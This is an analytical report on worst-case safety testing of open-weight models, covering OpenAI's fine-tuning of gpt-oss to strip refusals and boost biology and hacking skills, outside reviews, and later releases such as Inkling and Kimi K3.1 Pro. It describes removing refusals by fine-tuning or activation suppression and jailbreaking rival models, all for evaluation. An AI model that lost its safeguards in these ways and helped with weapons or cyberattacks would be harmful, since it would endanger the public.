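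gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July, chief executive Sam Altman had said that the company needed to run more safety tests first, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The model comes in two sizes, and OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" threshold, which for biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) answers no to both questions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity.

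### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch. An attacker who could do that would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

The attacker's seven-figure budget is large for fine-tuning. OpenAI's initial training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At the upper end of the budget, the attacker could therefore pay for as much computing as OpenAI used in that run, and would fall short of OpenAI mainly in expertise, data and money for failed attempts. OpenAI also gave the simulated attacker its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

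The attacker is much more skilled than the novices in the definition of High. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Assuming a skilled attacker is sensible for an open-weight model, because a skilled group can share its fine-tuned version with novices.

OpenAI's test did not cover some plausible routes to a more dangerous model. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's method, gave the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the weights for others to develop further. Such a company could have more resources than the simulated attacker and no wish to cause harm.

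OpenAI also did no fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, the third danger its safety framework tracks. It reasoned that gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in this area and had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so a little more training would not help much. It did test the released and helpful-only versions on such tasks. Its prediction about further training is plausible, but OpenAI didn't fine-tune the model to check it.

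### Removing refusals and adding skills

The anti-refusal training reduced refusals to nearly 0% without harming the model's general ability. OpenAI reported results for this helpful-only version separately from those for the versions with extra training, so readers can see how much of a gain came from compliance alone.

For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to search the web while solving problems, and added specialist material, some of it from experts. It chose browsing because web access had substantially raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the solver exploits a flaw in a program or website to find hidden text.

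OpenAI described this training only in outline and did not release the fine-tuned weights. This gives attackers less to copy, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly or test the fine-tuned models themselves without the company's help.

### Biology results

OpenAI's main comparison was with o3, which it had judged to be below High. METR described o3 as close to that threshold, and by the time gpt-oss was released, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of o3 to account for attackers who get around the released version's refusals.

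| Test | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts (the released version scored 0) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

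The score on the long-answer test rose from zero to above expert level, which looks like the most alarming result, but the test measures what the model can write about a threat. Finding the error in a failed experiment is closer to the help a novice in a laboratory would need, and the model did much worse at this relative to the experts. OpenAI had found in early experiments that this was the model's weakest skill and built extra training material to improve it. The model still fell short of the 54% baseline on published protocols, and OpenAI reported that no model it tested reached the median expert's 42%.

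The tacit knowledge test is harder to interpret. The 80% baseline is the score the experts would get if they pooled their answers and chose the most common one. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model beat that. A developer could describe the same result as above or below expert level, depending on which baseline it used. The model card ranks o3 first on this test, whereas Wallace and colleagues scored the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point higher than o3. They tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference means little.

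The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering work with particular pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI cautioned that the browsing software it used for DeepSeek's model made that comparison less certain.

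SecureBio also gave the fine-tuned model longer biological design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Overall, it found that the model was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. So although the two models had similar averages on the four tests, they probably differed more in practical use.

OpenAI also tried to raise the scores by asking the model each question several times and taking its most common answer. This didn't help on the tacit knowledge test, the only test for which OpenAI published such results. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge will often make the same mistake each time.

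### Cybersecurity results

OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges that were at high school or university level or had no assigned level. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked the model from visiting websites with solutions.

The training had little effect. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the fine-tuned model finished 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI then tried training gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and separately had it generate several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than 4 points.

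An attacker can also simply let the model try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would get with a formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model repeating its own mistakes. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and with a p of 10%, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds is 72%. If α is 0.5, 12 attempts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 31%.

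They estimated from gpt-oss's actual scores that it would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. This is a rough extrapolation, because OpenAI's standard score allows only 12 attempts. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws in private could perhaps make hundreds of attempts. Someone attacking a live system probably couldn't, because so many failures would attract attention.

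The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, emulated computer networks where the model must chain several steps together to complete an attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes, while the model card reports none.

Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning helped. A model could have come much closer to succeeding without its score changing. The zeros are also weaker evidence of inability than they seem. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, and 30 failures on one exercise are still consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 12 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. Failure on all five exercises makes such a high rate less likely, but doesn't rule it out for any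 one of them.

### Why biology improved and cybersecurity did not

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the released model had never refused a task. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures on cybersecurity tasks had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood the time limits on its tools, underused hints or gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so it wasn't surprised that training on a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix these problems.

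METR's elicitation guidelines suggest another explanation. Misunderstanding a time limit sounds like what METR calls a spurious failure, meaning one that is easy to fix. Better software around the model might have fixed some of these problems without any training. OpenAI used only simple software, and Wallace and colleagues cite several studies in which more elaborate set-ups that divided the work among several copies of a model improved results on security tasks. The small gain therefore shows that this training added little, but it is weaker evidence that the model had reached its limit.

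These results support requiring a helpful-only test more strongly than they support requiring task-specific fine-tuning. A helpful-only gpt-oss with a good browser would probably have shown much of what the fully fine-tuned biology model could do. In the cybersecurity tests, where refusals did not conceal any capability, specialised training made no clear difference.

But some of the gain from browsing also came from fine-tuning, because OpenAI had trained the model to browse better. The specialist biology data may have added little because there was so little of it. And OpenAI had to do the fine-tuning to find out that its effect was small.

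### What the fine-tuning may have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have brought out the model's full capabilities. Their training data was fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. The cybersecurity set had plenty of cryptography exercises but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with access to professional hackers' work might do better.

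Wallace and colleagues also did no further pretraining, the earliest stage of training, when a model absorbs most of its knowledge. An attacker could try this to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. But they thought it might not bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini.

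Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. This made them safer to run and avoided refusals, but a model could be better or worse at the real task than at the substitute. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had no scores from human professionals, but expected that a professional could solve every cyber range and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

The small datasets, simple software and missing early training would all tend to make the model look less dangerous than an attacker could make it. OpenAI didn't publish the High threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores were far enough below it that this wouldn't matter.

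### Whether gpt-oss added to the risk from open models

OpenAI based its claim about marginal risk on a comparison with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get around their refusals on the long-answer test, but it did not fine-tune any of them. Wallace and colleagues said they didn't have the capacity to fine-tune every model. In OpenAI's own biology tests, these models also had no browser, although the company estimated what browsing might add by testing a Perplexity research product that apparently uses DeepSeek R1.

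The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which helps OpenAI's argument. Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on a test and an unmodified rival scores 56. If the same training would raise the rival to 62, an attacker able to do that training gains nothing from gpt-oss on that test. OpenAI found only a small gap between gpt-oss and its rivals even with the comparison biased against its own model, so a fair comparison should give a smaller gap or none.

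However, the argument fails if OpenAI under-trained gpt-oss. For example, if a better attacker could raise gpt-oss to 68 and the rival to 62, the true gap would be 6 points, which is more than OpenAI measured. Under-training gpt-oss would make the estimate less cautious, and OpenAI's results don't show whether this effect outweighs the caution added by not fine-tuning the rivals.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. A group with one such chip may not have been able to run either larger model properly, so its alternative to gpt-oss would have been a smaller and probably weaker model. For that group, the release may have added more capability than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues accepted that ease of running and fine-tuning could matter, but they judged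 marginal risk by scores alone.

The estimated marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss also depended on when it was compared with other models. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, the best open-weight model available to it at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through OpenAI's process, and OpenAI's own tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology. The estimated marginal risk had therefore fallen within weeks, though gpt-oss was no less capable.

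If every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless next to the last one while open-weight models as a group become dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. They later narrowed their own conclusion slightly. The original abstract said the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

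### Why OpenAI asked for a methodology review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine its fine-tuning method. In this kind of outside check, called a methodology review, the reviewer studies the developer's method and evidence and recommends changes, but does not repeat the experiment. METR took the term from the Frontier Model Forum's (2025) report on third-party assessments. The Forum, an industry body, says such assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise.

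OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outside experts to review its method instead of doing the fine-tuning themselves. Worst-case fine-tuning takes large-scale infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. An outside team working alone would probably have produced a weaker adversarial model than OpenAI could, so its results would have been less informative. OpenAI thought the reviewers' time would be better spent looking for gaps in its method, and said it hoped to use the same approach in other areas where outsiders can't practically run the tests.

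This is a good reason not to ask a small organisation to redo the whole project, but a methodology review can't replace independent testing. A reviewer can notice a flawed test or training data that misses an important skill. Reading documents is much less likely to reveal a mistake in a training run or a better method that neither side had thought of.

SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, so part of the evidence on biology came from people outside OpenAI. OpenAI could also have let reviewers choose some of the training data while its own engineers ran the training, similar to the controlled fine-tuning access that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators. The reviewers could then have tested their own ideas about what an attacker might do without needing their own infrastructure.

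After an open-weight release, anyone with enough money and skill can check the developer's result by fine-tuning the published weights. But if they find that the developer underestimated the danger, it is too late to withdraw the model.

### What METR reviewed

METR started by reviewing an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried the method. The reviewers also met OpenAI's researchers, for an hour according to the model card. METR therefore based its recommendations on a trial run with a different model. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments, taking the advice into account, and METR later checked the published paper to see what had changed.

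OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that would either improve the elicitation or add tests. The recommendations also had to be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Reviewers could recommend only changes that would take less than three weeks, so they could not advise OpenAI on how to fix several of the weaknesses it later admitted. A company can add a dataset or rerun a test in that time, but it would struggle to collect a large body of expert work or build realistic hacking exercises. Repeating part of the model's early training with the filtered-out biology data restored could take much longer.

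METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency:

| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Further tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight, but METR considered one more partly addressed, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI was much more willing to improve its elicitation than to add tests.

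Some of the changes were substantial. METR focused particularly on the test on published laboratory protocols, because o3 had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. A model's score on this test could therefore determine whether OpenAI rated it High. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data closer to its questions. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training material on finding errors in protocols and built the new test on unpublished protocols, whose answers a model can't have seen online.

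METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, to state its assumptions about the attacker, and to show how scores changed with more computation. METR counted all three requests as implemented.

### The unpublished thresholds

In its remaining high-urgency recommendation, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High, with reasons. OpenAI explained why it used the published-protocols test, but said it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it had chosen them or how the pre-registration worked.

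OpenAI described in detail how it trained the model and how the model scored, but it did not say what score would have stopped the release, which is the most important step in the argument. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on the long-answer test and fell below it on the two protocol tests. Without the criteria, nobody outside the company can tell whether one more good result would have been enough to rate the model High, or whether it needed good results on all the tests.

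OpenAI's later decisions don't settle the question either. In response to the reviews, it kept the published-protocols test as a required part of the assessment. But it later rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology as a precaution, even though Astra scored well below the expert baseline on what appears to be the same test. A model can apparently be rated High without passing this test, so it is harder to know how much weight OpenAI gave gpt-oss's failure on it.

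As a compromise, METR suggested that developers who keep adding new tests could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share the new thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This would stop a company from choosing a threshold after seeing the score, and would take almost no work compared with the fine-tuning.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but that OpenAI had it edit a passage about the threshold criteria to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published papers. OpenAI regards the contents of drafts as confidential, so readers can't find out whether the draft was more specific about the thresholds.

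Such terms are normal for OpenAI's outside assessors. OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and offers to pay them, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. METR still published a criticism of the company under such terms. But when a developer chooses the reviewer, limits the scope and approves the text, a favourable review is weaker evidence than one from an independent body with its own right to information.

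### Recommendations OpenAI did not adopt

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations across all three reviewers and acted on 11. It said reviewers had labelled 12 as high-urgency and it had adopted nine of those. These figures don't quite match METR's account. METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six of them high-urgency. That leaves five of the 22 for the other two reviewers, so at most 11 could have been high-urgency. OpenAI may have counted or grouped some of them differently.

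OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting the other three. One reviewer wanted every test to use software that generates several answers and selects the best. OpenAI said it had already tried this in part and expected little benefit from rerunning every test. The cybersecurity results partly support that view, since choosing among several next steps produced only minor gains. They are weaker evidence for open-ended biology questions, where a model might recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one.

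Another recommendation was to drop the published-protocols test from the High criteria because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measures something the other tests don't and that removing it would leave a major gap. It was reasonable to keep running the test, but whether a low score on it should be enough to keep a model below High is a separate question that depends on the unpublished criteria.

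In the third rejected proposal, the reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how well gpt-oss and a stronger closed model would perform together if an attacker used gpt-oss only for questions the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse its biology questions, apart from those in the long-answer test, so the estimate would reveal little.

OpenAI was probably right about its own tests, but the reply reveals a weakness in them. Questions harmless enough for a closed model to answer can't be used to measure how much an open-weight model helps with the questions that closed models refuse. The comparison with o3 has the same problem. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that is slightly weaker than o3 may still be more useful to an attacker, because the public version of o3 refuses requests that the fine-tuned model answers.

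### How the result has aged

Open-weight models have since passed o3, which makes the gpt-oss result less useful as a guide to new releases. In August 2025, OpenAI could say that its fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. A developer releasing a leading open-weight model at the end of 2026 can't say that about its model, so it needs to compare the model with the danger threshold directly.

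The marginal risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen, since an attacker can now start with a better model, but its absolute risk may not have. The weights are still available, and training methods and the software around models keep improving, so an attacker in 2026 could make the same model more capable than OpenAI did in 2025.

The best models now score much higher on some of the tests. In 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below 36.4% on the unpublished protocols, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% a year later. The change in cybersecurity was larger. Wallace and colleagues had found all the models they evaluated meaningfully below High, but in September 2026 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the level above High. This shows how quickly a finding that models are below High can go out of date, though it doesn't show what anyone can do with an open-weight model, because Astra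 is closed.

The explanation for the weak cybersecurity result may not hold for newer models either. If gpt-oss gained little from hacking exercises because it used its time poorly and stopped too early, a model without those faults might gain much more from the same training. It might also gain less, if it already has the skills. Developers therefore can't assume from the gpt-oss result that cybersecurity fine-tuning is pointless for newer models.

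OpenAI chose not to repeat the exercise in October 2025, when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that sort content according to a written policy. In the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), it explained that it had fine-tuned the models from gpt-oss without any additional biology or cybersecurity data, so the earlier worst-case estimate still applied.

That was a fair use of the earlier work, because an attacker could already download the original gpt-oss and the new models had no obvious advantage as a starting point for fine-tuning. The same reasoning would not apply to a more capable open-weight model, or to one with new training in a dangerous subject.

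OpenAI does not appear to have published another full exercise of this kind. The clearest reason to repeat it would be a new open-weight model, and OpenAI listed no open-weight releases between 22 September and 4 November 2026. But the trial run on o4-mini, a closed model, shows that OpenAI can also use malicious fine-tuning on models whose weights it has no plans to publish. It could test its current closed models this way to estimate what someone who stole the weights could achieve.

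## Open-weight releases of 2026: Inkling, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Few developers of open-weight models have done anything like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, although the models have since become much larger. A 2025 experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models suggests that refusals hide a greater amount of dangerous knowledge in larger models.

### How the safety gap grows with model size

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI compared five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with multiple-choice questions. To measure compliance, they reworded the dangerous questions as open-ended requests, much as in the chemistry study of o1 and GPT-4o. They then removed the refusals, either with a small amount of fine-tuning or by suppressing the internal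 activity associated with refusing, and tested the models again.

Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly, and removing refusals left that knowledge largely intact. The altered models complied with most of the dangerous requests, which the original models tended to refuse. The safety gap therefore widened with model size.

Much of this follows from how the researchers calculate the gap, by multiplying accuracy by compliance. Suppose a small model gets 40% of the questions right and a large one 80%, and removing refusals raises compliance from 10% to 95% in both. The gap is 0.40 × 0.85 = 34 points for the small model and 0.80 × 0.85 = 68 points for the large one, even though both models originally refuse equally often.

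The measure probably makes the smallest models look more dangerous than they are. A model that knows no biology will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so it will seem to have some dangerous ability as soon as it stops refusing. The measure may understate what capable models can do, because Dombrowski and colleagues used small datasets, which they thought might not reveal everything a model could do, and did not train the models to be better at biology.

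If the pattern holds, the largest open-weight models of 2026 should have the widest safety gaps, but only in areas where the released versions refuse requests.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Llama 3 model. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, neither model was among the most capable available, so the decision to publish depended mainly on marginal risk, meaning whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether the models' handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising and running them, could make harmful abilities easier to use.

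Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users. FAR.AI covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested. The company says none of them found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what open-weight models already allowed. It also says those that examined safeguards didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The company doesn't specify whether FAR.AI, the only one to test weapons and hacking directly, had a version without refusals.

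Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and cybersecurity tests on these helpful-only versions. It found that they gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

The company describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities and credits OpenAI with the framework, but it mentions no further training in biology or hacking of the kind OpenAI gave gpt-oss. The result is good evidence of what happens when someone removes the refusals, but much weaker evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

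The published numbers are mostly about refusals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give scores on two public tests. FORTRESS contains harmful requests designed to get past refusals, along with similar but harmless ones. StrongREJECT contains plainer harmful requests. Higher scores appear to be better in every column:

| Released model | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
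|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

The model cards and the company's explanation of its release decision give no scores from the weapons and cybersecurity tests, for either the released or the helpful-only versions. They also leave out how often the helpful-only versions still refused, how much computing the training used, and whether it damaged their general ability. Readers therefore can't calculate Inkling's safety gap or check the claim that it is small.

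The missing scores matter because the company's main finding, that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", has several possible explanations. Inkling may have little dangerous ability to reveal. As with GPT-6 Astra's biology results, the released version may also have refused few of the questions, or the anti-refusal training may have made the model less capable. Scores for both versions on each test and a refusal rate would do much to distinguish these possibilities, and publishing them would give an attacker nothing useful.

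The marginal-risk argument has some indirect support. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very difficult academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 40.1%. An attacker looking for the strongest downloadable model would probably not have chosen Inkling. But these tests measure general ability, and a model can be better at biology than its overall ranking suggests.

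A compressed version of Inkling-Small fits on one Nvidia B300 chip, whereas Inkling needs at least four, and the smaller model does better on some science and coding tests. But groups with little hardware already had a comparable option in DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which is about the same size as Inkling-Small and also scores 40% on the same index of general ability.

Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and plans to publish a framework that includes conditions for stopping a release. It hasn't yet specified what evidence would count against publishing a model's weights.

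### Meta's Code World Model

Meta, by contrast, published detailed capability scores for Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, but did no adversarial fine-tuning. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) explains that the company assumed a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". Meta called fine-tuning a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it in future evaluations of open models.

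This assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because novices can use a version that an expert has retrained.

Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models from 2025, giving each ten attempts at every practical hacking task:

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional hacking challenges solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
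| Practice machines fully compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitation challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The small differences in the hacking tests could easily be due to chance, and the zero scores are no use for comparing the models. Still, the table gives readers results they can check, which Thinking Machines did not provide for Inkling.

Refusals may have lowered some of these scores. In some runs, a model described in general terms how to solve a challenge but never carried out the steps. Meta suspected that safety training was sometimes responsible, and noticed several of these "soft refusals" from gpt-oss. A helpful-only gpt-oss might have scored higher, which would make CWM look safer by comparison. If CWM also gave soft refusals, its scores are too low. Meta acknowledged that a more comprehensive evaluation would use malicious fine-tuning to get models to carry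 out the steps.

Anti-refusal training would have been far cheaper for CWM than for Inkling because CWM is smaller. Meta is probably right that CWM adds little risk, given its modest scores, but Meta didn't test the version an attacker would be most likely to use.

### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, so outsiders tested its safety after the weights were public. An independent study in April 2026 reported that removing the model's refusals by fine-tuning cost less than $500 and took about ten hours.

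At that price, Moonshot could easily have made a helpful-only version before the release. Wallace and colleagues gave their simulated attacker for gpt-oss a budget at least 2,000 times larger, although it also had to cover specialist training in biology and hacking. Cost may be a reasonable argument against full malicious fine-tuning, but it's a poor reason not to test a model of this kind with its refusals removed.

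K2.5's results also show how little an ordinary refusal test reveals about a safeguard's strength. In Thinking Machines' comparison, K2.5 scored 99.5% on StrongREJECT, higher than Inkling or Claude Fable 5, but only 54.1% on the harmful FORTRESS requests. A persistent user might therefore often have got help without retraining the model. Neither test measures how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

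K2.5 had substantial ability despite those refusals. It scored 87.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while three leading closed models from 2026 scored between 92.6% and 94.1%. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.6% to 95.0% for the closed models. Neither test measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, but scores this close to the frontier were a good reason to test for that help directly.

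### What government evaluators found in Kimi K3

Moonshot made its next major model, Kimi K3, available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were public, UK AISI and its American counterpart released a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities.

The first of two tests described in CAISI (2026), ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. But K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

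The second was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. The range had no active defenders, so a real network could be considerably harder to attack.

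K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits and attack the network. The evaluators tested it as supplied, whereas they had switched off external safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model the institutes compared it with, but its safety gap on these tests was probably close to zero, so a helpful-only version would have added little to the result.

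The institutes don't mention fine-tuning K3. They tested it before its weights were due to be released, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a few selected tests. Moonshot's own work over the next three months showed how much more the model could do with further training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (October 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish but kept general coding tasks.

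Moonshot then compared this version with one trained on the full data. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives Moonshot's figures for K3 and a rival open model from DeepSeek:

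| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained on the full data | 90.5% |

Removing the data undid only about a sixth of the gain over K3, but it moved the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. That matters if the aim is to avoid publishing the open-weight model that is best at hacking. But Maier points out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

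Even the 9.5-point reduction is uncertain. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, of which the models solved 7, 17, 18 and 19. A multiple of 21 would also fit, but with only 21 tasks, the filtered and unfiltered versions would differ by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Moonshot would need around 100 tasks to be reasonably confident that a gap of this size was real.

The increase from 33.3% to 90.5% is much too large to dismiss in the same way, and it is the strongest evidence among these releases that testing a model without refusals can badly underestimate what it could do after further training. K3 had not refused the evaluators' hacking tasks in July, so a helpful-only K3 would probably have scored about the same as the released one. Three months later, Moonshot had made K3 far better at hacking. An attacker would have found this hard to copy, because Moonshot's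 training was very large and covered hundreds of subjects, though a hostile state or a rival AI company might have been able to.

Moonshot's rule for releases also differs from that of Thinking Machines, which compared Inkling with existing open-weight models. In ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, so a model can pass Moonshot's test and still be much more capable than the open-weight models already available. Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind some closed models that had been public for at least three months.

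UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ranges. The results suggest that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, about five months after Anthropic released that model. Neither model completed the hardest range. On a small company network with real-time antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that both can complete the attack. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

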